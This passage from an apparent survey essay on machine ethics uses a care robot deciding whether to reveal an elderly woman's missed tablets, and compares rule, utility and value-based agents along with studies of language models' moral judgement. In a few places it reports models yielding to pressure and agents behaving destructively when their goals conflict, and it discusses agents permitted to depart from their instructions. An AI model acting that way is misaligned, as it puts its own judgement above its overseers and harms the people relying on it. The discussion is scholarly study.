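Annie's case is harder than the cigarette case. Her son cannot object to secrecy simply because missing her tablets may harm her, since the harm would be to her and not to him. He could perhaps appeal to his own distress, because contractualism recognises that people have an interest in those they care about. The danger to Annie's health counts as her own reason, with the weight she gives it. This respects her choice if she understands and accepts the risk, but if she has begun to forget what the tablets are for, the robot may give the danger far too little weight, however good its medical information is.

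Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the result by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who could not win by saying "privacy" five times might win by giving it a weight of 5. They expect that in practice designers would usually set the weights or infer them from the context, which makes exaggeration harder but also makes it harder for Annie to correct a wrong weight. The framework also gives only one verdict, so nobody can respond to it and get a second one. The researchers name this as a subject for future work.

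### Learning a reason from a correction

In these designs, an objection may change one decision and leave the agent's standing rules untouched. A learning agent can keep what it has heard. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* describes one way of teaching it, a framework called AJAR, in which software judges supervise the agent during training. Each judge looks after one moral value and has a graph of arguments for and against what the agent has just done. In one version, the judge works out which arguments survive and gives a reward of

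pros ÷ (pros + cons),

or ½ if none survives on either side. If three arguments in favour survive and one against, the reward is 0.75. The system then combines this with the other judges' rewards and with the reward for the agent's ordinary task. The judges have reasons, but the agent receives only a number.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a 2025 thesis by Lisa Dargasz, describes an agent that learns the reason itself. The agent has to carry a parcel over a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water, where they will drown unless the agent rescues them, and the agent may knock them in if it collides with them. It stores its moral reasons as *default rules*, which normally hold but can give way to others, an approach it takes from the philosopher John Horty:

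- δ₁: if someone is in the water, rescue them.
- δ₂: if someone is on the bridge, do not push them in.

The agent does not have to start with either rule. At first it might walk past a drowning person because nothing in its memory connects that person with a duty. The moral judge, which could be a group of stakeholders, tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds δ₁ to its set. It can also learn from this kind of feedback to rank the two rules when it cannot obey both. Separate components turn these duties into behaviour, for example by learning through trial and error how to carry out a rescue. In the first experiments, the prototype learned its reasons from such feedback and acted on the duties it inferred.

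A correction of this kind lasts, and applies wherever the same morally relevant facts occur. The thesis regards this as a source of moral robustness, but it is also a risk, because a bad correction applies just as widely. According to the thesis, an agent that learns to put rescue first and pushes one person off the bridge to save another is arguably reasoning soundly. A different judge could easily teach it the opposite. The agent cannot ask why, or point out that the person it pushed will now need rescuing too.

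The agent therefore responds only to reasons from its judge. In the prototype, the judge is a rule-based program that simulates human feedback, so the experiments do not show what the agent would do with a mistaken or dishonest judge. If Annie's robot worked this way and its maker were the judge, her account of her fall would not affect the robot's judgement until someone at the company accepted it.

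### False arguments and real threats

Bench-Capon would let an agent take arguments from anyone who may be better informed than it is. He gives the example of a chess program that can either force a draw or play on in a position it will lose against best play. If it considers only its own game, it takes the draw. But if its team needs a win, it should play on and hope for a mistake. An agent that can accept arguments from outside can learn this from a teammate, even if its designers never thought about team matches.

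The same openness exposes the agent to deceit and threats. In Bench-Capon's example, an armed grasshopper can give the ant an argument he had not considered, that he will die if he refuses to give her food. Bench-Capon proposes a separate stage of reasoning, before the agent compares any values, in which it decides what to believe and what others are likely to do. It should consider whether the speaker is trustworthy, how likely the claim is in itself, and whether other evidence supports it. This may require estimating probabilities. The agent can then decide whether a possible benefit is worth the risk, though Bench-Capon adds the moral condition that one may risk one's own welfare but not other people's.

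That condition matters a great deal for Annie's robot. Her claim that she fell on Tuesday is easy to believe, and the robot may have heard the fall. Her claim that she has rung her doctor is one a person might well make up to end the conversation, but the robot could check it by asking to speak to the surgery. If it wrongly believes her, she is the one who suffers. But if it insists on proof of everything she says, she may reasonably feel interrogated and stop explaining herself.

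An agent that decides for itself what to believe is well defended against lies, but much less so against threats. The ant can find out if the grasshopper is bluffing about having a gun, but if she really has one, her argument is true, and an ant who checks it carefully will hand over the food. Bench-Capon thinks that giving in would not be unethical, and for a single ant that seems right. But if a robot's program runs in thousands of homes, people will learn that it gives in to credible threats and will make more of them. Its designers may want it to refuse some demands even when refusing has bad consequences, as governments sometimes do with kidnappers.

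The belief stage also cannot deal with a bad argument that contains no false statement. Annie's son might truthfully tell the robot that he loves his mother and lies awake worrying about her. The robot should believe him, but it still has to decide whether his worry entitles him to her medical history. The contractualist framework is more useful for this, since it would treat his distress as a reason to be weighed against her objection.

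### Telling reasons from pressure in a language model

The problem is more acute for language models. A model receives facts, arguments, flattery and repeated demands as text in the same conversation, and may have no separate step for deciding what to believe. The earlier finding that models changed their justifications depending on who seemed to be asking is concerning, although a model can change its justification without changing its verdict.

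It is not enough to count how often a model changes its mind. Suppose a model has advised the robot to tell Annie's son. A tester could continue the conversation in several ways, starting afresh each time:

| Reply to the model | What a responsive model should do |
|---|---|
| "Her doctor stopped these tablets last week." | Reconsider, because the danger may be gone |
| "Her doctor's surgery has a new receptionist." | Keep its verdict |
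| "You're wrong. Think again." | Check its reasoning, but change its verdict only if it finds a mistake |
| "They are only vitamins", when the case describes heart tablets | Point out the contradiction |

A model would be giving way to pressure if it changed its verdict equally often after all four replies, and ignoring a good reason if it never changed it. Models sometimes give different answers by chance, so the tester would also need to ask the original question repeatedly without any challenge. The tester would then need to repeat the test from the opposite starting point. A model that gives up a bad verdict merely because someone insists has reached a better answer, but it would probably have given up a good one just as readily.

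## How much of the wider context a moral decision must take in

Suppose someone tells Annie's robot that her doctor stopped her tablets last week. She has still missed three doses, but there is no longer any reason to report them. Many other facts could also reverse the decision, and no agent can look for them all, so designers have to decide how far the agent should search.

### Four kinds of context

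A decision about Annie's tablets could depend on:

- *How the situation arose.* She may have forgotten the tablets, or given them up because they made her dizzy.
- *What will follow later.* If the robot tells her son tonight, she may hide her next fall from it.
- *The larger activity the decision belongs to.* Reminding her about tablets is one part of her care, and the main aim of that care may be to keep her in her own home.
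- *Facts the designer did not foresee.* The manufacturer may recall the tablets, so that taking them is more dangerous than missing them.

An unforeseen fact is any fact the designer left out, so it can also belong to one of the other three kinds.

Many ethical agents use state diagrams, which can easily lose history because a state lists what is true now, and two different pasts can lead to the same state. Bench-Capon points out that an ant who looks only at the present should feed the hungry grasshopper, but an ant who knows why the grasshopper is hungry may have grounds to refuse. A designer can add an entry to each state, such as whether the grasshopper has asked for food before, so that the ant can forgive her once but not repeatedly. However, each yes-or-no entry can double the number of states.

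Language models may give history more weight than people do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared people with 19 configurations of language models on healthcare decisions, varying what a patient had known beforehand. People's judgements hardly changed. Nearly every configuration reacted more strongly than people did on every question, and the patient's knowledge also affected how the models allocated care. The models treated a patient who had received wrong information much like one who had received none. Many philosophers think blame should depend on what a person knew, so the models' sensitivity to the patient's knowledge is not necessarily a fault.

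### A draw that loses the match

Bench-Capon illustrates the larger activity with an example from team chess. The program can force a draw, which is its best choice in the game alone. But its team needs a win, so it should play on in case its opponent makes a mistake.

Suppose the program has a 5% chance of winning and a 95% chance of losing if it plays on. With 1 point for a win and ½ for a draw, the draw is worth 0.5 and playing on is worth 0.05. If only winning the match counts, then in the same board position the draw is worth 0 and playing on is still worth 0.05.

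Bench-Capon discusses how a utility maximiser and a value-based agent would handle this position. The table's requirements for a rule follower are inferred from his account of exceptions to rules.

| Agent | What it would have to represent | What it does if nobody thought of team play |
|---|---|---|
| Rule follower | The state of the match, and an exception to a rule such as "take a draw rather than risk a loss" | Follows the rule and draws |
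| Utility maximiser | The state of the match, a score for the team's result, and the chance that this opponent will make a mistake | Maximises its own result and draws |
| Value-based agent | An argument that the team needs a win, and a ranking of the team's success above its own record | Draws, unless someone supplies the argument |

The utility maximiser must consider the opponent's ability and the time left on the clock as well as the match score. Chess programs normally assume that the opponent will find the best reply. On that assumption, playing on is worth nothing to the team either, so the program has no reason to prefer it.

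The value-based agent starts by arguing against the draw because the team needs a win. A second argument attacks this one on the grounds that playing on loses against best play, and the reply is that best play is never certain. Once the agent accepts that reply, it can justify the draw only by ranking its own record above the good of the team, and anyone who inspects the ranking can see that this is selfish. But a teammate who supplies the missing argument may not have supplied the ranking. If the agent has never compared the team's success with its own record, the arguments for drawing and for playing on defeat each other, and it has no basis for a choice.

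Bench-Capon expects people to reject the utility maximiser's defence and to call the draw unethical because it puts the program's record before the team. That seems too harsh if the program had no information that it was part of a team. Elsewhere he distinguishes misjudgement from moral error, and a draw made without that information looks like misjudgement.

### Reasoning about what to do without the norm

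The chess designer could have foreseen team matches, but nobody can foresee everything. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, base an argument on this:

1. A norm serves some value.
2. In an open environment, situations will arise that the designer did not envisage. In some of them, obeying the norm harms the value it serves, as with the park bollards and the ambulance.
3. No list of exceptions can cover every such situation, so an agent must sometimes violate the norm.
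4. The agent cannot learn from the norm when to violate it or how. It must therefore be able to work out what to do without the norm, by reasoning about the values at stake.

They add that punishments can make the problem worse, because an agent that expects a penalty has less reason to break a norm even when it should.

Their worked example is the British rule of driving on the left, which they take to serve progress and safety. A stationary obstacle blocks the lane, another car is approaching, and both cars can stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, so there are 25 combinations of actions.

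| Driver's action | Other driver's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue or slow down | Any | The driver hits the obstacle and loses both progress and safety |
| Stop | Any | The driver loses progress but stays safe |
| Change lane | Continue or slow down | The cars collide, and both drivers lose progress and safety |
| Change lane | Stop | The other driver loses progress |
| Change lane | Change lane | The other driver loses progress and safety |
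| Change lane | Mount the pavement | Pedestrians may be in danger |
| Mount the pavement | Any | Pedestrians may be in danger |

Most drivers would stop, because changing lane is safe only if the other driver gives way. If no car is approaching, changing lane lets the driver make progress again without endangering anyone. Changing lane is also better than mounting the pavement, which would break the same rule at some risk to pedestrians. The values therefore help the driver decide both whether to break the rule and how. Langley's hospital driver also had to make both decisions.

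The example explains the method well, but it only weakly supports the claim about unforeseen situations, because parked cars are common and a designer could easily write an exception for them. Bench-Capon and Modgil deliberately treat such exceptions as violations of the main rule. In a truly unforeseen case, the value-based agent is also limited, because its diagram lacks the new fact. It can cope better than a rule follower only if it can add such facts or accept them from others.

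Reasoning from values may also leave more than one defensible choice. Bench-Capon and Modgil imagine that the ant has agreed to pay the grasshopper for singing, and then the harvest fails. The ant will starve if he pays her, and she will starve if he does not. Bench-Capon and Modgil think he could justify either decision.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) treats an agent's permission to deviate from its instructions as a design choice. It describes five kinds of agent that have the same rescue task and planning abilities but differ in when they may change the task during execution for moral reasons, such as finding another victim nearby. A designer could use this scheme to let an agent depart from its instructions while limiting the grounds on which it may do so.

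### The case for rules that people can predict and check

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that an agent that may break its norms will be hard for people to predict or check. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, argue that if a community treats something as a moral value, it should demand high standards of verification from any system that could seriously harm it. One verification method is *model checking*, in which software examines every state that a model of the system can reach and checks whether a required property holds. Dennis and Fisher favour explicit logical rules partly because such rules are easier to check this way.

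Bench-Capon agrees that norms make behaviour more predictable. Drivers can plan because they know which side of the road others will use. Without shared norms, each agent would have to reproduce the reasoning of everyone around it, including how they rank their values. Annie also benefits from predictability, because she has much less reason to confide in the robot if it promises to keep her secrets but reconsiders the promise every evening.

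However, an agent that breaks rules can still be checked. Dennis and Fisher describe ETHAN, a system studied in scenarios with unmanned aircraft. In normal circumstances, it relies on behaviour that engineers have already tested or verified. In exceptional circumstances, a planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as a rule of the air or the rule against colliding with people. ETHAN then ranks the plans using an ethical policy for that context. Its developers used model checking to verify that it violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse. This check does not protect people if the planner mislabels a plan or the policy ranks the principles badly.

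Fixed rules are the better choice in closed systems such as online auctions, and Bench-Capon and Modgil accept that they can work there. But their argument is persuasive for parks, roads and homes, where unexpected things happen and strict obedience can lead to a death. A driver, for example, should normally keep left but should swerve to avoid a child if the other lane is clear. ETHAN's division between normal and exceptional circumstances suits such places, provided the agent can recognise exceptional circumstances when they arise.

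### Finding the features that matter

An agent can recognise an exceptional case only if it notices the facts that make the case exceptional. Most tests of language models do not measure whether the models notice such facts. Snoswell and colleagues found that the great majority of the evaluations they surveyed used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant features.

Kilov and colleagues tested the difference in 2025. They asked models and people to do five things with each scenario:

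1. identify its morally relevant features;
2. weight their importance;
3. give moral reasons why they matter;
4. combine the reasons into an overall judgement;
5. say what further information might affect the judgement.

Their first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research whose relevant features were fairly obvious. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered the questions. The researchers chose the best human answer to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and picked the better one on each of the five tasks.

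For the second experiment, the researchers adapted 12 new scenarios from unpublished stories. They removed morally loaded language and left the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people judged the results.

The table gives the scores, in log-odds, for identifying relevant features. The public's score is 0 in both experiments, and a positive score means judges tended to prefer the model. A score of +0.33 means judges would prefer the model's answer to the human one about 58% of the time, and −0.35 means they would prefer it about 41% of the time.

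| Model | Features pointed out | Features to be found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No significant difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 |

No model did significantly worse than the public on any task in the first experiment. In the second, Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion, so the models' main weakness was in identifying what mattered. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task.

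The models were relatively good at noticing missing information. Four of them did this better than the public in the first experiment, and Gemini kept a notable advantage in the second. But the researchers explicitly asked what else might be relevant, whereas a robot talking to Annie's son would have to realise for itself that it should ask a question before answering him.

The contrast between the experiments has more than one possible explanation. The models may have seen the published scenarios in training, so with the other scenarios they may have lacked the help of memory as well as obvious features. The human answers were also the best of several, while the models were judged on their first answers. The judges may have responded partly to style, and 12 scenarios about personal relationships are a small sample.

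### Results for the models of 2026

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They then added emotional stories, irrelevant details or unrelated chat histories to the cases, asked again, and measured how similar the new lists were to the old ones.

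The added material often changed the number of features a model listed, but not their general meaning. Average similarity ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is the maximum. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. A much smaller and older model sometimes scored that low, so the measure can detect failure.

Unlike the 2025 experiment, this one did not compare the models with people. It also used the cases whose wording expressed moral concerns most clearly, whereas the earlier study had removed such wording. The results suggest that newer models can keep track of an obvious moral feature amid noise. They provide less evidence about whether the models can find a feature that the wording does not signal. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that listed the same vague features for every case would also score highly.

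Verdicts may be less stable than lists of features. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) had earlier tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with the same emotional stories. An unpleasant story, such as one about a foul smell, made the small Llama model about 30 percentage points less likely, on average, to choose the clearly right action in simple cases. These models were weaker and had to choose an option without reasoning first, so the result may not apply to the strongest models of 2026.

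An agent should respond to relevant context, but language models and people differ in which context affects them most. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, then spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close. Most of the resulting shifts made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Most models reacted most strongly to the benefits, while the 132 people in a small survey reacted most strongly to personal closeness. Newer closed models kept to the rules more and reacted less to context.

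It is debatable which of these reactions are improvements. Vivid screams do not make an injury worse, so an agent that ignored them might judge better than a person. But an agent that ignored all such changes would be too rigid. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports this fault in tests of moral common sense. The survey also warns that models with good moral judgement on paper can behave destructively as agents when their goals conflict or others pressure them.

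Recent agents are also poor at asking for the facts they need. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses. When the models had all the facts, 5% to 28% of their initial plans were unworkable. When they had to ask for missing facts, 58% to 98% were. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that would change the best plan, and 32% to 41% of similar facts that would not. These were not moral problems, but a care robot that was as indiscriminate in its questions could easily miss the one about Annie's doctor.

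### When to stop looking

Considering more context quickly increases the computation needed. The two drivers have 25 combinations of actions at each step, so looking three steps ahead produces up to 15,625 sequences. Adding a pedestrian with two options raises this to 125,000. Predictions also become less reliable as they get longer. If each step has an independent 90% chance of being right, a five-step prediction has a 59% chance of being right throughout.

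Bench-Capon takes one stopping rule from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought it as much a mistake to decide from only a situation's most general features as to scrutinise every detail of a familiar one. Wiser people, according to Hare, think hard about crucial questions and condense their answers into principles they can reuse. An agent could likewise follow rules in ordinary cases and, if it has time, reason from first principles in unfamiliar or critical ones. But emergencies are often unfamiliar as well as urgent, so the agent may have little time for this reasoning in the cases that most require it.

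Another approach is to search only the most promising possibilities. A program can ignore those in which other people behave very unusually, and norms help it judge what is usual. But if a driver does cross into the wrong lane, the program may have ignored that possibility.

Horty's *dominance* test does not require estimating how likely each future is. An action is wrong only if some alternative is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. The test rules out the draw when applied to the whole chess match. If the opponent makes a losing mistake, playing on wins the match, and if not, the team is no worse off than with a draw. If only the game is considered, neither choice dominates, so the test allows both. The test still requires a complete list of outcomes.

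Robots can also limit the number of actions they examine. Dennis and Fisher report that an early version of Winfield's robot evaluated every possible action in a simplified space, while a later version sampled only some of them. A sample may miss the best action, so researchers in Bristol planned to let the ethical part of the system request more options when the sampled ones were not ethical enough. Such a robot could stop searching at the first acceptable action.

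When the missing context is what a person wants or knows, a short question may be enough. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a home robot could check whether a smoker understands the dangers and, if so, leave the smoker alone from then on. Annie's robot could ask whether she knows that stopping her heart tablets suddenly is dangerous, and whether her doctor has approved of her stopping. Clear answers to both questions could help the robot decide more than a long search through its other records about her would.

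## Which values to classify by, and who ranks them

Even with all the facts it needs, Annie's robot still has to work out which values they affect and which of those values takes priority. Health, privacy and autonomy are obvious labels for her case, but a designer needs a list that also covers decisions nobody has thought of yet. Many designers borrow one from psychology.

### Rokeach's list and Schwartz's

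In 1973 the psychologist Milton Rokeach published a list of 36 values. Eighteen are *terminal* values, or end states of existence, such as freedom and equality. The other eighteen are *instrumental* values, or ways of behaving, such as honesty and responsibility. Rokeach had no theory of what kinds of value exist, so he aimed for wide coverage. He gathered values from the literature, from interviews in Michigan and from words for personality traits, then cut this huge collection to a short survey. The University of Colorado's *Rokeach Values Survey* adds brief definitions that help in applying the labels, such as "dependable and reliable" for "responsible."

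Shalom Schwartz, another psychologist, drew heavily on Rokeach's lists but added a theory that values express three universal requirements: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with one another, and the welfare and survival of groups. He sorted 56 values into ten types: benevolence, universalism, self-direction, achievement, stimulation, hedonism, security, conformity, tradition and power. *Basic Human Values* describes them as orientations that people in all cultures recognise. Schwartz arranged the types in a circle, with compatible motives next to each other and conflicting motives on opposite sides. Security and self-direction conflict in this scheme, much as Annie's health and autonomy do.

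Schwartz and his colleagues later divided the ten types into 19 narrower values. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012) tested the new list on 6,059 people from ten countries and found that they distinguished the 19 values. According to de Wet et al. (2022), Schwartz thought nobody could definitively settle whether such a list is complete, but he could fit virtually every item from different cultures' lists into one of his ten types.

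Both lists record what people care about, much of which has little to do with morality. Boissier and colleagues point out that power, for example, is not a moral value, and that such surveys may miss some moral values. A designer could remove the non-moral items, but she would have to use her own moral views to decide which to remove. Boissier and colleagues therefore warn that any model of values rests on an implicit value system.

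### One disclosure under four sets of labels

Some designers start from a list of moral concerns instead. *Moral foundations theory*, which Haidt helped develop, originally had five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The table, made for illustration, uses each list to label the robot's decision to tell Annie's son about the missed tablets.

| List | Telling the son promotes | Telling the son demotes |
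|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's 36 values | Being helpful, being responsible | Freedom, being obedient |
| Schwartz's ten types | Security, benevolence | Self-direction, benevolence |
| Schwartz's 19 values | Personal security, caring | Freedom of action, dependability, face |
| Five moral foundations | Care | Loyalty |

Health and privacy are not on Rokeach's list or among Schwartz's ten types, so broader labels have to stand in for them. The robot could use the ten types to tell Annie that her security outranked her self-direction. This would be accurate, but it would leave out that the robot had given away a secret.

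Benevolence appears on both sides in the second row. Telling the son shows concern for Annie's welfare, but it also breaks a confidence she relied on. Schwartz's longer list separates these considerations into *caring*, which is devotion to other people's welfare, and *dependability*, which is being reliable and trustworthy. In value-based argumentation, if the arguments from caring and dependability are both labelled "benevolence", each defeats the other and no ordering of values can settle the matter. Labelling them separately allows an ordering to decide between them.

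The five foundations leave out Annie's autonomy. Boissier and colleagues reproduce a comparison that matches the foundations only to Schwartz's social values and lists autonomy among his personal values. A robot that used the five foundations could not count her independence as a reason to stay silent, however its designers ranked them. A later version of the theory adds liberty, which would allow the robot to do so.

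Redescribing the facts can also move a value label from one action to its opposite. Bench-Capon and Modgil first say that the ant promotes justice by refusing to feed the idle grasshopper. They then suppose that the ant had enjoyed the grasshopper's singing all summer and ought to pay for it. Justice now requires the ant to give her the food, so an ant that ranked justice first would reverse his decision without changing his values.

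### When a ranking and a set of weights disagree

Suppose the designer settles on health, autonomy and privacy, in that order of importance. Under a *strict ranking*, the robot chooses by the highest-ranked value on which its options differ and ignores the rest. Similarly, when an action affects several values, Bench-Capon and Modgil consider only the most preferred one. With *numerical weights*, the robot adds up the weights of the values each option serves.

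| Value | Rank | Weight | Option that serves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 1 | 5 | Tell the son |
| Autonomy | 2 | 4 | Keep the secret |
| Privacy | 3 | 3 | Keep the secret |

Under the ranking, telling the son is the better choice, because health comes first. Keeping the secret is better under the weights, because the two lesser values total 4 + 3 = 7, against 5 for health. The results differ, even though both methods put the three values in the same order, because two lesser weights can add up to more than a greater one.

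With weights of 4, 2 and 1, telling the son would win by 4 to 3, and the methods would agree. They always agree if each weight is larger than the sum of all the smaller ones and each option serves a value either fully or not at all. If an option can serve a value partly, the methods can disagree again. For example, if telling the son did only a tenth as much for Annie's health, it would score 0.4 against 3, but it would still win under the strict ranking.

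Verheij (2016), in *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design*, offers a formal treatment that can accommodate both methods, because it ranks whole situations instead of single values. A *case* describes a possible situation, including what the agent does and which values it serves. A *case model* is a pair (C, ≥), where C is a finite set of consistent and mutually incompatible cases and ≥ orders them by preference, with ties allowed. An argument from premises φ to a conclusion ψ is *presumptively valid* if and only if C contains a case that

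1. implies φ ∧ ψ, and
2. is at least as preferred as every case in C that implies φ.

The agent considers the cases in which its premises hold and may draw any conclusion that is true in at least one of the best cases. Verheij gives the example of a driver who can maximise either speed or safety. If the driver prefers the case with more safety, "drive safely" follows from "drive". If the two cases tie, a conclusion from either case follows, but the conjunction of the two conclusions does not.

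For Annie's robot, one case would be "the son asks, the robot tells him, and her health benefits." Another would be "the son asks, the robot says nothing, and her autonomy and privacy benefit." The strict ranking puts the disclosure case first, but the weights of 5, 4 and 3 put the silence case first. Verheij's definition applies equally to both orders, so it makes the disagreement precise without resolving it. He based the approach on his earlier work on legal evidence, which connected such orderings with probabilities.

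A case model can also make a verdict depend on context. In another of Verheij's examples, a risk of collision supports braking hard, but the same risk with someone close behind supports braking gently. But designers may have to write and order many cases. Verheij needed ten cases to represent a hierarchy of only eight elements from a series of court decisions.

### Values that resist ranking

Verheij requires that, for any two cases, the agent either prefers one or regards them as tied. Many philosophers deny that all values can be compared like this. Suppose Annie cannot say whether it would be better for her son to help with her tablets or for him never to find out about them. If the options were tied, a small improvement to one should settle the question. But if her son promised not to tell the rest of the family, which would make his helping slightly better, she might still be undecided.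 In that case, the original options were not tied and neither was better, which no case model can represent.

The example of Annie shows that a designer who demands a complete ordering from her may be recording a preference she does not have. It does not prove that the values are incomparable. A defender of complete orderings could reply that one option is better and Annie does not know which, and her behaviour would look the same either way.

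Value-based argumentation is more flexible because an audience may leave two values unranked, which leaves the agent with two defensible choices. Bench-Capon and Modgil accept this because they think morality may determine only part of the ordering. The robot still has to respond to Annie's son tonight, so it may need another way to choose, such as defaulting to silence. It should then tell Annie that both choices were defensible. Numerical weights make it harder to tell her this because they usually produce a winner, even when the numbers are little more than guesses.

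### Putting the weights on facts

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) assign weights to facts rather than to principles in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*. They extend the assumption-based method that Liao and colleagues used to explain the value-driven agent's decisions. In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The robot may assume that it should act beneficently, that it should respect autonomy, or both. The risk of physical harm has a weight of 7, and the patient's refusal has a weight of 9.

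Beneficence and the risk support giving the medicine, but giving it to someone who refuses contradicts respect for autonomy. Autonomy and the refusal support withholding it, which contradicts beneficence because of the risk. The principles therefore attack each other. Each attack has the weight of the weakest fact behind it, so both have a weight of min(7, 9) = 7.

The user sets an *inconsistency budget*, β, which is the weight of the heaviest attack the system may ignore. If β is 0, the system finds two defensible positions. One is to act beneficently and give the medicine, and the other is to respect autonomy and withhold it. If β is at least 7, the system also finds a position that accepts both principles and supports both actions. Nobody could do both, but the β needed to accept both principles indicates how serious the conflict is. The system then compares the weights of the actions,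 which are 7 for giving the medicine and 9 for withholding it, and recommends withholding it by a small margin. A human operator can overrule this.

Baldi and colleagues wanted to avoid weighting principles in advance, but their recommendation arguably does so anyway. To compare a risk of 7 with a refusal of 9, the system has to treat one point of danger as equal to one point of reluctance, which gives beneficence and autonomy equal weight. In the example, the patient's reduced mental capacity also raises the estimated risk without making her refusal count for less, though a nurse would consider whether it should. The method is more persuasive for showing a person the available positions than for choosing between them.

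### Who should set the ordering

A robot needs an ordering of values before it meets its first user, so the designer usually supplies one. Bench-Capon and Modgil think the ordering must be acceptable to the society in which the agent will act, though several orderings may be acceptable. They would reject one that allowed the ant, when he had plenty of food, to withhold payment for singing he had asked for. Following Atkinson and Bench-Capon, they also rule out selfish orderings. Within these limits, they doubt that every agent should share the same ordering, because this would impose the designer's view of morality. Some diversity may also help agents fill different social roles.

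Bench-Capon and Modgil would look at a society's laws and stories to find out what it accepts. Courts often decide difficult cases by preferring one value to another, and a program called AGATHA searched for the ordering of values that best explained a set of past decisions. Such an ordering would need updating, since even courts that follow precedent sometimes "bow to changing values", as a US Supreme Court justice put it. Fables and parables are useful because their authors wrote them to recommend a particular ordering.

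Bench-Capon and Modgil do not propose to extract norms from large datasets. A rule found that way is supported only by the number of examples that fit it, whereas a single high court ruling can establish an exception. According to Baldi and colleagues, Edmond Awad and others instead propose to ask the public about simplified conflicts between values and use machine learning to extract principles from the answers.

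Psychological surveys partly support a social default. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that, across 82 countries, most societal groups rank values in a similar order on average. A default ordering might therefore suit many countries better than expected. But the paper also reports large differences between individuals, so the default would still be wrong for many of the people who live with the robot.

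Societies can also be unjust. Bench-Capon and Modgil show how a model society could develop feudal norms, in which the powerless work to feed a leisured class. Such a society can stabilise itself by adding *deference* as a value, which people promote by knowing their place. It then ranks deference above justice. An agent that learned its values from this society's laws and hymns would help preserve it. The ban on selfish orderings forbids a lord to rank his own amusement above a peasant's life, but it does not prevent anyone from ranking deference above justice.

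Annie has a strong claim to rank the values used in decisions about her tablets, because the health, privacy and autonomy at stake are all hers. If she had an infectious disease, keeping it secret could endanger the visiting nurse, so Annie's preference for privacy should not settle the matter. The Jiminy Advisor and the contractualist value filter each give other affected people a say in such cases. A sensible arrangement would let users rank the values that concern only themselves, within limits set by society, and give other people a say in decisions that affect them.

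It may be hard to find out how Annie ranks her values. Boissier and colleagues distinguish the values people endorse to meet social expectations from the values that guide what they do, and add that people rank their values differently in different situations. On a questionnaire, Annie might put health first because that seems the sensible answer, and then protect her privacy every time the two conflict. It would be better for the robot to ask her about particular disclosures, such as whether it may tell her son about a fall.

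### The values that language models express

Language models can label a decision with values without a list from the designer. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Anthropic used a language model to extract the values its model Claude expressed in hundreds of thousands of real conversations, and found 3,307 distinct ones. Many were practical, such as helpfulness and professionalism. Others depended on the subject. Claude tended to express "healthy boundaries" when it gave relationship advice and "historical accuracy" when it discussed controversial events. This list is far more detailed than Rokeach's, but most of it concerns how to be a good assistant. The study also had no human answers to the same questions to compare with Claude's.

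Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, made that comparison. They collected dilemmas from an online forum where people describe something they have done and ask whether they were in the wrong. To reduce the risk of memorisation, they had a model rewrite the posts and kept only those it never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, each with a written reason. They asked models for the same number of judgements on each dilemma.

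Russo and colleagues then used a language-model classifier to extract values from all the reasons. It found 3,783 different expressions, which the researchers and five annotators reduced to 60 values.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions that went to the ten most common values | 35.2% | 81.6% |
| Share of mentions that went to autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Diversity of values within a dilemma (normalised entropy) | 0.57 | 0.46 |

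Nine of the ten most common values were the same for people and models, but the models used them much more often. Some of this difference is expected, since the human reasons came from a large crowd and the model reasons came from about ten models from 2024 and early 2025. But an adviser that explains nearly a quarter of what matters as "autonomy" may miss distinctions that people would draw.

The models' verdicts also differed most from people's when people disagreed. Russo and colleagues measured the gap between how often people and models judged an action acceptable. A panel combining the models had an average gap of 22 percentage points, which rose to about 30 on the most divisive dilemmas.

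Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by giving a model a short profile of weighted values before each judgement. They sampled these profiles from the values people had mentioned in dilemmas on the same topic. The average gap fell to 8 points, and the ten most common values' share of mentions fell to 51.3%. Profiles based on six moral foundations, a less detailed list, did not help at all. The choice of list therefore evidently mattered, since merely giving the model a different profile each time was not enough.

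### Prompts that supply a value system

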